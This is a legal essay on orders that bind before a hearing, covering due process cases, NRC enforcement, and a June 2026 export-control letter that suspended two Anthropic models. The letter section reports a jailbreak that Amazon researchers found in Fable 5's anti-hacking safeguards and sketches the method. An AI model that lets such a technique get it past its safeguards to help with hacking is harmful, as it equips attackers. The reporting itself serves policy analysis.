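# Orders that take effect before a hearing: what nuclear, aviation, securities, recall and environmental law offer for stopping AI training

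## What an immediately effective order is and why courts allow it

An immediately effective order is an agency order that binds from the moment the agency serves it, before the recipient has had a hearing. American regulators use such orders to ground pilots, close mines, halt trading in a company's shares and remove bank officers. The recipient must obey the order first and can contest it later in a hearing, an agency appeal or a court case (post-hoc review).

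An agency ordinarily gives notice and hears the other side before deciding. In *Mathews v. Eldridge*, Justice Lewis Powell (1976) put the wait between asking for a hearing on disability benefits and getting a decision at 10 to 11 months. Even a hurried hearing takes weeks, which is too slow when spoiled food can make people ill in an afternoon.

Two bills in the House of Representatives would give federal officials a power of this kind over frontier models, the most capable AI models. A developer makes such a model in a training run, a continuous computation in which thousands of specialised chips adjust the model's internal numbers over weeks or months. Some of this training is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and a score for each attempt guides the next adjustment. At intervals the developer saves a checkpoint, a copy of the model's state from which an interrupted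 run can resume. Staff can also load a checkpoint for internal use, meaning work inside the company such as AI research, long before the public sees the model. An order that only barred release would therefore let both training and internal use continue. If an order only stopped the computation, the developer could still use the checkpoints it had already saved.

### The parts of an order

Seven features describe any immediately effective order, and a banking law illustrates all of them. That law, which the U.S. Supreme Court considered in *Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation v. Mallen* (1988), lets a federal banking agency suspend an officer of an insured bank who has been charged with a crime of dishonesty. The third column gives the law as it stood when the Court ruled.

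| Part | What it settles | The bank-officer law |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | What must happen before the agency may act | A charge of dishonesty or breach of trust that carries more than a year in prison, and a finding that the officer's continued service may threaten depositors or public confidence |
| Evidence required | How strong the proof must be | The formal charge itself, which in a federal felony case normally means that a grand jury has found probable cause |
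| Scope | Who must stop doing what | The officer leaves the post and takes no part in the bank's affairs; the bank stays open |
| Stay | Whether a challenge suspends the order | No; the suspension holds until the hearing and any appeal are over, unless the agency lifts it |
| Duration cap | The date on which the order lapses unless the agency takes a further step | None; the suspension lasts until the criminal case ends or the agency lifts it |
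| Reviewer and timetable | Who hears the objection, and how soon | The agency itself, within 30 days of a request, with a decision within 60 days of the hearing |
| Remedy | What the recipient gets if the order was wrong | The suspension ends; the provision grants no lost pay |

A strong safeguard in one row can make up for a weak one in another. The bank law has no duration cap, but its evidence comes from a grand jury, a body outside the agency. An early end date matters more when an agency acts on its own suspicion, and the agency must not be able to avoid that date by renewing the order. In *SEC v. Sloan* (1978), the Supreme Court stopped the securities regulator from issuing consecutive ten-day trading suspensions on the same facts. A right to review can also be weaker than it looks, since some environmental laws keep the recipient out of court until the government sues to enforce the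 order.

### Why a hearing can come afterwards

The Fifth Amendment forbids the federal government from taking life, liberty or property without due process of law, and the Fourteenth Amendment applies the same rule to the states. Property here includes a licence, a job and goods in a warehouse. The parties in the leading cases disputed when the owner must have a hearing, not whether one was required.

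*North American Cold Storage Co. v. City of Chicago*, decided by the U.S. Supreme Court in 1908, began in October 1906, when city health inspectors went to a warehouse and demanded 47 barrels of poultry that they considered putrid and meant to destroy. The company refused. It argued that there was no emergency, because the poultry would keep unchanged in cold storage for three months, which gave the city time to hold a hearing. Its lawyers added that once the inspectors destroyed the poultry, the owner would have no evidence left to prove it had been wholesome.

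The company lost. Justice Rufus Peckham reasoned that the inspectors' finding did not bind the owner, who could sue them afterwards, and that they would then have to prove to a jury that the food was unfit. Putting the burden of proof on the officials partly answers the point about lost evidence. As for the three months, Peckham replied that somebody would have to guard the poultry in the meantime, which would cost money, and that the guard might fail. He left it largely to the legislature to decide whether a hearing could safely come first.

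The inspectors had gone further and shut the entire warehouse, which held about $2 million of goods on average, until the company gave up the barrels. Peckham thought this "arbitrary and wholly indefensible", although the company had set the issue aside to get a ruling on the ordinance. A sound reason for acting at once does not justify an order much broader than the danger requires.

*Ewing v. Mytinger & Casselberry* (1950) extended the principle to a product that the government never claimed was harmful. Federal officials had found probable cause, meaning reasonable grounds, to believe that a booklet sold with a vitamin supplement called Nutrilite was misleading. Eleven seizures followed between September and December 1948, each in a separate lawsuit. The U.S. Supreme Court acknowledged that multiple seizures could do a business irreparable damage but upheld them, reasoning that a hearing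 at some stage is enough when only property is at stake. It also held that the trial court had no power to review the finding of probable cause before the seizure cases came to trial.

*Ewing* is weaker support for agency orders than its language suggests. The officials' finding had no effect unless the Attorney General agreed to sue, and each seizure opened a court case in which the distributor could defend itself. Justice Robert Jackson's dissent also raises a serious objection. He pointed out that the trial court had found, largely on undisputed evidence, that the government brought the many suits to harass the distributor and injure its business before any trial, and that no emergency justified them. The majority did not overturn those findings and hardly discussed them. Justice Felix Frankfurter agreed with the majority on the constitutional question but dissented because he could not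 answer Jackson's objection.

*Mathews v. Eldridge* gave courts a general method for deciding whether a hearing must come first. George Eldridge had received disability benefits since 1968. In 1972 a state agency decided, from a questionnaire and medical reports, that he had recovered, and his payments stopped before any oral hearing. The Supreme Court held that the Constitution allowed this and told courts to weigh three factors: the private interest at stake; the risk of error under the existing procedure, together with the probable value of extra safeguards; and the government's interest, including the cost of those safeguards. Eldridge's interest was real, but he would receive full back payment if he won. The risk of error was modest because doctors' written reports settle most such cases. The Court had required a full evidentiary hearing before a temporary loss only once, in *Goldberg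 v. Kelly* (1970), where welfare recipients might have had nothing to live on while they waited.

Eldridge had seen the agency's reasons and answered them in writing before it cut off his benefits. The recipient of an emergency order may get no such chance, so the case is stronger support for acting before a full hearing than for acting without warning.

### One mistaken order, worked through

Suppose an inspector closes a dairy after a laboratory finds listeria, a dangerous bacterium, in its milk. The milk is clean, but the sample was contaminated at the laboratory. In this invented example, closure costs the dairy $20,000 a day, a hearing takes 15 days, and one in ten such laboratory results is wrong. If the milk were contaminated, each day of sales would do $200,000 of harm.

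The private interest is the $300,000 that the dairy loses if it is wrongly closed for 15 days. With a one-in-ten risk of error, closing first costs an average of $30,000 per order. The government's interest is the harm that closing first prevents. If the hearing came first, customers would be exposed for 15 days to milk that is contaminated nine times out of ten, at an average cost of $2.7 million, so the balance strongly favors closing first.

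Suppose an extra safeguard is available, such as a reliable second test that takes one day. Running it before the closure would allow another day of sales, with an expected harm of $180,000. Running it the day after the closure exposes nobody and reduces the dairy's loss from a mistaken closure from $300,000 to $20,000, or $2,000 on average per order. The test is therefore worth running, but just after the order. If the danger were only sour milk, causing $1,000 of harm a day, the test should come first, because a day's delay would cost $900 on average, compared with $2,000 for closing first. When to test therefore depends on how large the harm is, and judges seldom have a figure for that.

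In every version, the dairy bears the loss from the mistake. Eldridge could collect his missed payments, and the owner of the Chicago poultry could sue the inspectors, but a closed business has no automatic claim to lost sales. The Federal Tort Claims Act, which lets people sue the United States for many wrongs, excludes claims over officials' discretionary decisions. Unless Congress writes compensation into the statute, the recipient's main protection is a quick review.

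### How soon the hearing must follow

In a case about a harness-horse trainer, John Barchi, the Court held that the Constitution requires a prompt hearing and decision after a licence is suspended. Be Alert, a horse he trained, finished second at Monticello Raceway in New York in June 1976, and a urine test then showed a drug. State rules presumed that the trainer had either drugged the horse or guarded it carelessly. Barchi denied wrongdoing, and two lie-detector tests supported him, but the state suspended his licence for 15 days. He could ask for a hearing, but the law set no date for one, gave the racing board 30 days afterwards to decide and kept him suspended in the meantime.

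In *Barry v. Barchi* (1979), the U.S. Supreme Court accepted that a state could suspend Barchi, a horse trainer, for 15 days without a prior hearing. An interim suspension required only probable cause, which an expert's report of a drug test could establish before anyone had cross-examined the expert. The Court still ruled against the suspension, because Barchi would probably have served all 15 days before the state had to prove anything. It saw little or no public interest in delaying the full hearing once the suspension had begun. A partial concurrence was stricter and would have required the full hearing while the trainer could still avoid the harm, either before the suspension or immediately after it began.

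Two years later, in *Hodel v. Virginia Surface Mining* (1981), the Court considered orders that stop an industrial operation already under way. Of these cases, it is the closest to a halted training run. Federal law allowed officials to order an immediate stop to surface mining that broke its rules. A trial court had found that 30-day cessation orders without notice or a hearing denied due process, according to *Virginia Surface Mining & Reclamation Ass'n v. Andrus*, a case summary in the Environmental Law Reporter. The U.S. Supreme Court disagreed. It held that an agency may act without a prior hearing where swift action is necessary to protect public health and safety. It also pointed to the objective criteria that governed the orders, which leave an inspector less room for error or spite than general discretion would.

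*Mallen* then addressed how long a delay is too long. A grand jury indicted the president of a small Iowa bank in December 1986 for making false statements to the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), the agency that insures bank deposits. The FDIC suspended him in January and set a hearing for 19 days after he asked for one. He went to court instead, and a judge blocked the suspension because the law allowed up to 90 days between the request and the decision.

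The U.S. Supreme Court reversed unanimously. It considered how much a delay harms the private interest, the government's reason for the delay, and how likely the first decision is to be mistaken. It concluded that ninety days would not always be too long, because a careful decision takes time and the public has an interest in getting it right. The indictment was perhaps most important to the justices, because it meant an independent body had already found probable cause and a baseless suspension was unlikely. The ruling therefore offers less support to an agency that has gathered and judged all the evidence itself.

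Congress's original 1966 law gave suspended officers no hearing before or after the order. A lower court found that unconstitutional in 1976, and Congress added the 30-day and 60-day deadlines in 1978.

### Licensed and unlicensed businesses

Many of the businesses that regulators can stop at once hold a licence. Section 558(c) of title 5 of the United States Code, part of the Administrative Procedure Act, sets the general rule for suspending or revoking one. Before starting proceedings, a federal agency must give the holder written notice of the facts and a chance to show or achieve compliance. It need not do so if the holder acted wilfully, or if public health, interest or safety requires otherwise. "Licence" here covers permits, certificates, registrations and most other forms of official permission.

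An agency's power to suspend must come from the statute it administers. Section 558(c) only removes a procedural obstacle in urgent cases. Due process still applies, because a licence can be property, as Barchi's was.

A licence makes it easier to stop an activity. The agency knows who the holder is and usually has inspection reports and written conditions that the holder must meet. Because the activity is illegal without the licence, suspending the licence makes continuing unlawful. If a business needs no permission, the government must point to a law that the business is breaking or a statute that authorises orders against anyone who creates the danger. Without one of these, it has no grounds to ask a judge for an injunction.

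Regulators can enforce a licensing law even against an operator who has no licence. The Office of Surface Mining's *Surface Coal Mining and Reclamation; Interim and Permanent Program Regulations* (1982) changed the agency's rules so that it could issue cessation orders to people mining coal without a valid permit. A missing permit is a simple trigger for an order, but only where a law requires one. No federal law requires a licence to begin a training run, so an agency that wanted to halt one would have no permission to suspend, and section 558(c) would not help it.

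## The June 2026 order that took two Anthropic models offline

Export control law lets the Commerce Department require a single company to get a licence to export a stated item, even if the company needed none the day before. The department does this by sending the company an is-informed letter. On Friday 12 June 2026, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent one to Anthropic about its newest and most powerful models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic switched off both models for every customer that night. Lutnick withdrew the requirement 18 days later.

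### From release to withdrawal

Ten days before the letter, the White House had chosen a voluntary approach. According to S&P Global (2026), an executive order of 2 June directed agencies to set up a scheme in which developers could give the government access to a frontier model up to 30 days before release. The order expressly disclaimed any mandatory licensing or preclearance, according to the law firm Spencer Fane's analysis, *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026).

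Anthropic released the two models on 9 June. Fable 5 was the public version, with safeguards meant to stop people using it for hacking. Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) reports that a person close to the company told Reuters the government had helped test Fable 5 and had approved its release. Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, then found a "jailbreak", a way round the safeguards. Amazon told senior officials about it on the evening of Thursday 11 June, according to *Lessons Being Learned with Fable* in the newsletter keepingpacenews.

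Lutnick's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. Eastern Time the next day, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published that night. Spencer Fane says Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply. The letter required Anthropic to get a licence before exporting either model to any destination or to any "foreign person" anywhere, as quoted in *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a Bloomberg report reprinted by News Times. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties.

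The order allowed Americans to keep using both models, but the restriction also covered foreign nationals inside the United States, including those who worked for Anthropic. Anthropic had no way to check nationality in real time, since an internet address shows only roughly where a user is. It could therefore be sure of complying only by cutting off access for everyone.

Talks began at once, and Anthropic's technical staff met Commerce Department officials on Monday 15 June. The day before, more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts had signed an open letter supporting the company. On 26 June Lutnick released Mythos 5 to a list of approved organisations. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) reported that this release also covered those organisations' foreign employees and Anthropic's own. Fable 5 remained blocked until 30 June,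 when Lutnick lifted the requirement for both models. *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (Baran, 2026) reported that Anthropic planned to begin restoring Fable 5 the next day.

### Two legal authorities that do not quite fit together

Commerce has regularly used is-informed letters to stop sales of chips and chip-making equipment to particular buyers in China, as Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) explains. These letters are private and take effect without a public rulemaking. The June 2026 letter was unprecedented in its breadth, covering every foreign national in the world.

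Lutnick cited two provisions. The first is section 744.22(b) of title 15 of the Code of Federal Regulations, reproduced in *§ 744.22 Restrictions on exports, reexports, and transfers (in-country)* by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). BIS runs export controls within the Commerce Department, and this rule lets it tell a company that it needs a licence because of an "unacceptable risk" that an item will reach military intelligence in China, Russia or another listed country. BIS can act without consulting the public, but only on the basis of that risk.

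The second provision, subsection (b)(1) of the U.S. Code's *Title 50—War and National Defense § 4817*, names no countries. It allows interim controls on emerging technologies, and the example in the text is informing a person that an export needs a licence. However, it applies only to technology that the government has identified under subsection (a), through an interagency process that includes a public comment period.

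Neither provision therefore fully supports the letter, because the regulation allows fast action but is narrow, and the statute can reach further but requires an earlier public step. Commerce could answer that only a worldwide rule would prevent diversion, since a user in a friendly country might pass the model's answers to a Chinese agency. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), another law firm's analysis, accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave the concern some factual basis, but calls a worldwide requirement on these grounds unprecedented.

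On 18 June, four members of the House asked Lutnick whether his department had followed the public process before treating the models as an emerging technology (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). BIS Under Secretary Jeffrey Kessler later gave a partial answer at a House hearing covered by S&P Global. He testified that the letter had not gone through an interagency review and that none was required. He said an is-informed letter does not need formal sign-off from the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review licence applications. That may be correct for letters under the regulation, but it does not explain how Commerce could use section 4817 without the identification step, which is a separate requirement.

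### Whether using a model is an export

A second legal problem would have remained even if Commerce had followed every step. Export law treats releasing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States as an export to that person's home country (a "deemed export"). Anthropic's customers, however, only send questions over the internet and get replies, while the model's weights, the billions of numbers that make it work, stay on the company's servers.

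BIS had told industry in advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of software is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred, as Mayer Brown notes. In January 2026 the House passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that many members thought existing law did not cover it.

One of the government's two replies is that access gradually gives away the technology through distillation, in which someone asks a model a huge number of questions and trains a rival on the answers. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds this unconvincing. Engineers can also reconstruct source code from a finished program, with effort, yet the rules on deemed exports expressly exclude finished programs.

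The law professor Alan Rozenshtein gave the other reply in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026), suggesting that some of the models' answers might themselves count as controlled technology, for instance if they helped a user build a cyberweapon. He called the legal framework plausible on its face. On this theory, Commerce could restrict dangerous answers, but to justify cutting off all foreign use it would have to show that Anthropic's filters could not block those answers.

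Section 4817 also bars Commerce from using it to control anything described in section 1702(b) of the same title, which protects "informational materials" such as publications. The statute Lutnick cited therefore includes this protection, although the Harvard essay treats it as a limit on sanctions law that export regulations lack. Whether a model or its answers qualify is unsettled. Commerce has the strongest case for restricting access by Anthropic's foreign employees who work directly with the weights, and a much weaker one for restricting access by ordinary customers.

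### The letter as an emergency order

The seven features that describe any immediately effective order show how much the letter left open.

| Part | The letter of 12 June |
|---|---|
| Trigger | An official finding of an unacceptable risk that foreign military intelligence would obtain the models |
| Evidence required | No stated standard of proof |
| Scope | No access for foreign nationals anywhere; in practice, no access for any customer |
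| Stay | None unless the Under Secretary grants one |
| Duration cap | None; the requirement ran "until further notice" |
| Reviewer and timetable | The Under Secretary, with no fixed deadline |
| Remedy | An end to the licence requirement; neither cited provision offers compensation |

Lutnick named the risk that the regulation requires him to identify, diversion to military intelligence, but did not give the facts behind it. Anthropic said it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak, which essentially consisted of asking Fable 5 to read a specific codebase and fix its flaws. The demonstration Anthropic reviewed revealed a few minor, known vulnerabilities, and the company said other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find them too.

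Officials and their allies described a far more serious problem. According to Rozenshtein, David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, said the jailbreak made a cyberweapon usable and that Anthropic had refused a request to fix the flaw or withdraw the model. If Anthropic did receive that request, it had some warning, though probably no more than a day. Kessler denied that a phone call had prompted the letter. He said the government had based it on its own evaluation of the risk, and he pointed to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department body that assesses AI models.

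The two accounts could both be true, because a technique that exposed only minor flaws in one test might expose worse ones in another. Outsiders cannot tell whether it did without seeing the government's tests. *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* (Hoefer, 2026) adds a single-source report that officials also feared a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. Anthropic says that nobody raised this concern with it.

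The order's form fits the concern about China better than the concern about the jailbreak. An American criminal could use a jailbreak as easily as a foreign spy could, yet the letter did not restrict Americans' access. If the jailbreak was the real concern, an order to block the technique or suspend Fable 5's coding functions would have been narrower and more effective.

Some of the facts favour acting before a hearing. Amazon reported the flaw on a Thursday night, and a public comment period would have left the flaw open for weeks at least. But Commerce could have acted as quickly with an order that had an end date. The suspension in *Mallen* was also open-ended, but it rested on a grand jury's finding. Commerce relied on its own assessment and, as far as the public record shows, no outside body checked that assessment before the order took effect.

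Anthropic was also unlikely to get a licence, since BIS reviews applications under section 744.22 with a presumption of denial, so its remaining option was to negotiate. According to Spencer Fane, Anthropic trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases, and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the safeguards and judged them extremely strong. Anthropic also promised to work with the government on standards for its future releases, which went well beyond fixing the flaw in Fable 5. Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments, but he set no criteria for doing so.

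### How little the Administrative Procedure Act applies

In 50 U.S.C. § 4821, Congress exempted almost all export control decisions from the Administrative Procedure Act, the general law on how federal agencies must act. The exemption removes the duty to invite public comment on new rules and the Act's requirements for formal hearings. It also removes section 558, although that section's notice rule protects existing licences and Anthropic had none. Most importantly, it removes the Act's chapter on judicial review, which lets courts set aside arbitrary agency decisions. The exemption has two exceptions, one of them in the section on penalties.

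The comment period in section 4817 still applies despite the exemption, because it comes from the export statute itself. Courts can also generally hear claims that an official exceeded the powers Congress granted or violated the Constitution. The Bureau of Industry and Security appears to expect some cases to reach a judge, since its *Part 756* includes a procedure for protecting national security information during judicial review.

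The same rules let anyone directly harmed by a BIS action appeal to the Under Secretary, apart from listed exceptions such as challenges to regulations. An older text, in Chan Robles' *§ 756.2 Appeal from an administrative action*, requires a decision only "within a reasonable time" and keeps the action in force during the appeal unless the Under Secretary grants a stay. An appeal would have been awkward for Anthropic because Lutnick had signed the letter, so the company would have been asking Kessler to overrule his own superior.

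The lack of a deadline is probably the letter's weakest point under the Due Process Clause, because *Barchi* requires a prompt hearing once a suspension has begun. A judge might still allow more delay where national security is at stake. Anthropic's customers had even less protection than the company did, because nobody had to notify or hear them.

Legion LegalTech, a customer that had built its platform on Fable 5, filed the first lawsuit in federal court in Washington on 23 June. It asked the judge to cancel the order and signalled that it would seek an injunction, as The Next Web (2026) reported. It argued, among other claims, that Commerce had exceeded its statutory authority. Lutnick withdrew the requirement a week later, so there was no longer anything for an injunction to suspend.

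In its statement of 12 June, Anthropic supported giving the government power to block unsafe deployments through a statutory process that was transparent, fair and based on technical facts. Rozenshtein also wants Congress to set standards and a procedure, and one of the two House bills would forbid a repeat of the June order. Kessler, however, told the House committee that he did not think more regulation "equates to more national security".

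### Why the order did not stop training

The letter restricted who could access two finished models. It did not require Anthropic to stop a training run, delete a checkpoint or limit the computing power it used. American employees could still use Mythos 5 inside the company, including for research on its successor.

Export controls can slow training indirectly. For two weeks the letter barred Anthropic's foreign employees from both models, and Rozenshtein warned that such a restriction could shut out some of the researchers needed to fix the flaw. A longer ban could deprive a developer of much of its technical staff. But the power covers only transfers to a foreign country or a foreign person. Kessler told the committee that developers who ignored the voluntary scheme now knew BIS had tools to limit the "dissemination" of their models. A company that trained a dangerous model on American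 servers, with American staff, and kept it for internal use would not be disseminating it, so Commerce could not stop the run with an is-informed letter.

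## Nuclear Regulatory Commission orders

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses civilian reactors and many users of radioactive material. Its staff can order a licence holder to shut down at once, whereas the Commerce Department could not stop Anthropic's work. Federal nuclear rules have allowed immediately effective orders since 1962, according to *Hearings on Challenges to the Immediate Effectiveness of Orders* (2015), an NRC notice that amended the procedure.

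### From the order to a ruling

The eCFR's *§ 2.202 Orders*, in title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations, sets out the procedure. The NRC first serves an order on a licence holder or anyone else under its jurisdiction, including an individual employee. The order must allege a violation, a potentially hazardous condition or other facts that justify action, and specify what the NRC proposes to do. The recipient normally has 20 days to answer under oath, admitting or denying each allegation, and can demand a hearing. An ordinary order takes effect only on a later date, which leaves time to challenge it first.

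The NRC can make an order effective immediately if public health, safety or interest requires it, or if the violation or the conduct that caused it was wilful. The second ground does not require urgent danger. The NRC reasons that it relies on licence holders to obey the rules and report honestly, so it loses confidence in a company that knowingly breaks a rule.

A recipient can contest an immediately effective order in two ways. Demanding a hearing puts the whole order in dispute. A motion to set aside immediate effectiveness disputes only whether the order should bind the recipient while the case is pending. The recipient files this motion with the answer or earlier, and a presiding officer decides it, usually an Atomic Safety and Licensing Board, a panel of three judges inside the NRC. The motion must argue that the order rests on "mere suspicion, unfounded allegations, or error" and include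 affidavits or other evidence.

The NRC staff, who issued the order and defend it, normally have five days to reply in writing. The presiding officer must then rule "expeditiously", which the NRC said in 1992 would generally mean within 15 days. The order remains in force throughout because the presiding officer has no power to grant a stay.

If the presiding officer upholds immediate effectiveness, that ruling is the agency's final decision on the issue, and the recipient can then go to a federal appeals court. If the presiding officer sets immediate effectiveness aside, the ruling goes to the commissioners who head the NRC and has no effect until they act. Section 2.202 sets no deadline for them. The presiding officer can also postpone the full hearing for good cause, as long as the delay is consistent with due process, and the order has no maximum duration.

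### How much evidence the staff need

The staff must have adequate evidence, a standard the commissioners have compared to probable cause. It requires reasonably trustworthy information that would lead a reasonably cautious person to believe the charges. That is more than a suspicion, but the staff need not show that the charges are more likely true than false. They must have adequate evidence both that the recipient broke a requirement and that the breach was wilful or created a risk that called for immediate action.

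The harm does not have to be imminent for an order to take effect before a hearing. In March 1979 the Nuclear Engineering Company declared that it was ending its licence for a radioactive waste site near Sheffield, Illinois, and stopped looking after the site. NRC inspectors visited twice and found no security, a fence in need of repair, and sinkholes in the burial area, some of which exposed waste. An NRC director ordered the company to resume its duties immediately, and the company objected that he had not alleged an immediate threat to health.

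In NRC's *Memorandum and Order*, the commissioners upheld the order, holding that a hidden condition can justify immediate action if the harm might be impossible to correct later. Here, water could carry radioactive material off the site, and nobody could retrieve it once it had escaped. The same argument would cover weak security around a frontier model's weights, since a developer cannot retrieve stolen weights either.

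### Safety Light

Safety Light Corporation, which had about 30 employees in Bloomsburg, Pennsylvania, made self-luminous signs with tritium, a radioactive form of hydrogen. Cleaning up its contaminated site would cost an estimated $50 million to $120 million. The company could not guarantee that much money, so the NRC waived the usual guarantee on condition that it paid $7,000 to $9,000 a month into a clean-up fund. In 2003 it missed nine payments, totaling $81,000. Its vice-president, William Lynch, had spent the money on wages and suppliers. He argued that if the company had gone bankrupt, it could have paid nothing more into the fund.

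The NRC staff learned of Safety Light's missed payments in November 2003. Investigators interviewed the company's officers, who also gave their side at a conference in July 2004. The staff suspended both of the company's licences in December 2004, with immediate effect. Safety Light asked a licensing board to set aside the immediate effect and sent its last overdue payment the same day.

Three judges denied the motion in the Atomic Safety and Licensing Board's *Memorandum and Order* (2005). Safety Light argued that it had not acted wilfully, because it lacked the money and never meant to flout its licence. The judges replied that a violation is wilful, even without a wrongful purpose, if the company knows what its licence requires and chooses not to do it, or shows careless disregard for the requirement. Safety Light admitted that it had known about the payments and had decided not to make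 them.

The judges did not decide whether the missed payments also endangered public health, but they noted that an NRC inspection completed a month before the order had found the company's compliance adequate. That finding seemed to weaken any claim of an urgent threat. The judges' decision on immediate effectiveness was final, so the licences stayed suspended while the company continued its separate challenge to the suspension.

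*Safety Light* therefore offers little support for emergency powers. The staff had waited a year, which was probably long enough to hold a hearing first, but the wilfulness ground let them act without doing so.

### Geisen and the 2015 amendments

On 4 January 2006 the NRC banned David Geisen, a former employee of the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio, from the nuclear industry for five years, effective immediately. It alleged that he had helped submit information to the agency that he knew was incomplete or inaccurate. A jury later convicted him of making false statements to the NRC. The judge had told jurors they could convict him if he either knew the statements were false or had deliberately avoided finding out, and they did not specify which they had found.

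The NRC's misconduct rule required proof of actual knowledge, so the conviction did not settle the agency's case. After a full hearing, a licensing board found in 2009 that the staff had not proved Geisen knew the information was false. By then, more than three years of his five-year ban had passed. The commissioners agreed with the board in 2010.

Geisen never challenged the immediate effect of the ban, so no judge tested the staff's evidence early on. The board nevertheless used his case to criticise the procedure. One of its judges, Michael Farrar, pointed out that section 2.202 could be read to require the recipient to prove that the order lacked adequate evidence. He also thought that the NRC should impose immediate bans to prevent future danger, not as routine punishment for past conduct.

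In its 2015 amendments, the NRC responded to the concern about proof by dividing the burden between the two sides. The recipient must first file a motion with evidence that the order is unfounded. The staff must then persuade the presiding officer that adequate evidence supports the charges and that immediate effect is warranted, and they lose if the officer cannot decide.

The amendments also confirm that the presiding officer can hear live testimony, including cross-examination, when it would help in deciding the motion. Either side can request it. But the officer cannot issue subpoenas or order discovery for this purpose, so the recipient cannot compel a reluctant witness to appear or make the staff hand over their files. NRC described the amendments as clarification, and the *Safety Light* judges had already put the burden of persuasion on the staff. The agency added that live testimony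 would not endanger the public even if it caused delay, because the order would remain in force. That is true, but the delay would also keep the recipient under the order for longer.

The nuclear industry wanted much more. Ginsberg (2014), in *NEI Comments on Proposed Changes to Deliberate Misconduct and Immediate Effectives Rules*, made the case for the Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade association. She asked the NRC to:

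- reserve immediately effective orders for imminent risks and make them no broader than the risk requires;
- explain the danger in concrete terms and release its investigation report;
- stop treating wilfulness as a sufficient ground on its own;
- require "clear and convincing" evidence, the standard federal prosecutors must meet to detain a defendant before trial as a danger to the community;
- let a ruling against the staff take effect immediately unless the commissioners grant a stay.

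The NRC declined, saying that changes of this size went beyond a clarifying amendment and that the industry could petition for a separate rule.

The higher standard of proof would have suited *Safety Light*, where the staff had a year to investigate. It would work badly for a suspected fault in a running reactor, because engineers may need weeks to find out whether the fault is real. The last request is stronger, because a board that has seen both sides' evidence can judge better than the staff could when they issued the order, yet the staff's view prevails until the commissioners act.

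### Shea

Joseph Shea, a vice-president at the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a power company owned by the federal government, faced that problem. In August 2020 the NRC staff banned him from NRC-licensed activities for five years, effective immediately (*In the Matter of Joseph Shea*). They had concluded that he dismissed a manager, Beth Wetzel, partly because she had raised concerns about a "chilled work environment", in which employees are afraid to report problems. NRC rules forbid such retaliation.

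Shea asked a licensing board to set aside the order's immediate effect and won by two votes to one. In the Atomic Safety and Licensing Board's *Memorandum and Order (Granting Motion to Set Aside the Immediate Effectiveness)* (2020), the majority reasoned that because the staff had charged him with deliberate misconduct, they needed adequate evidence that he knew he was causing a violation. Shea showed that a TVA review board and the company's lawyers had both found grounds for dismissing Wetzel that were unrelated to her concerns. The staff called these reviews "window dressing" but had no evidence for this yet. Their lawyer said only that they would show later that the legal review was not independent.

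Judge William Froehlich dissented. The staff had submitted an investigation report, based on sworn statements from more than 20 people, that found deliberate misconduct more likely than not. He thought the majority had weighed conflicting evidence that it should have left for the full hearing. His objection is fair, since a probable-cause test does not usually require a judge to decide which side is right. The majority's stronger argument is that the offence required knowledge, so the staff needed some evidence of it.

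Safety Light had admitted what it knew, but Shea denied it. Even a low standard of proof can be hard to meet when officials must show what someone was thinking. They avoid this difficulty by basing an order on a physical hazard.

Shea's victory did not lift the ban, because the commissioners still had to act on the ruling. The ruling came 71 days after the order and 42 days after he filed his motion. For Safety Light, the figures were 45 and 26 days. Both rulings took longer than the NRC's general target of 15 days, although Shea's case included an extra round of written arguments.

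The staff had also brought a separate case against TVA over Wetzel's dismissal and other alleged violations. In November 2021 a licensing board ruled for the company on three of the four violations, according to *NRC Rescinds Entire Enforcement Action Against TVA*, an account by TVA's law firm, Pillsbury. The staff then withdrew the entire case, including the fine, as the Atomic Safety and Licensing Board's *Order (Granting Joint Motion for Termination)* (2021) confirms. The legal tests for a company and an individual differ, so this did not settle whether Shea was guilty. But it shows that an order can take effect on charges that the staff later drop against someone else.

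### The rule since Executive Order 14300

In May 2025 President Donald Trump's Executive Order 14300 directed the NRC to overhaul its regulations so that the country could expand nuclear power. As of 9 July 2026, the date of the eCFR text, the overhaul had not changed the procedure for immediately effective orders. The NRC amended section 2.202 on 30 March 2026, but only to add references to part 53, a new set of licensing rules for reactors. Those references concern changes to existing licences and designs. Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Expected NRC Executive Order 14300 Rulemaking Timeline* (2026) treats part 53 as separate from the executive order's programme.

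Two completed rules under the order affected NRC hearings. The agency repealed some of its hearing rules in November 2025 (Morgan Lewis, *NRC Issues Final Rule Revising Certain Rules of Practice*, 2025) and loosened the format of mandatory licensing hearings (NRC, *Increased Flexibility in the Mandatory Hearing Process*, 2026). Neither rule appears in the amendment history of section 2.202.

A third proposal, NRC's *Streamlining Contested Adjudications in Licensing Proceedings* (2026), would speed up disputes over most licence applications. As of 1 September, the agency planned to publish the final version on 20 October 2026. The proposal covers companies seeking permission to operate, so it should not affect enforcement orders, though the final text could differ.

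### Shutting down working reactors

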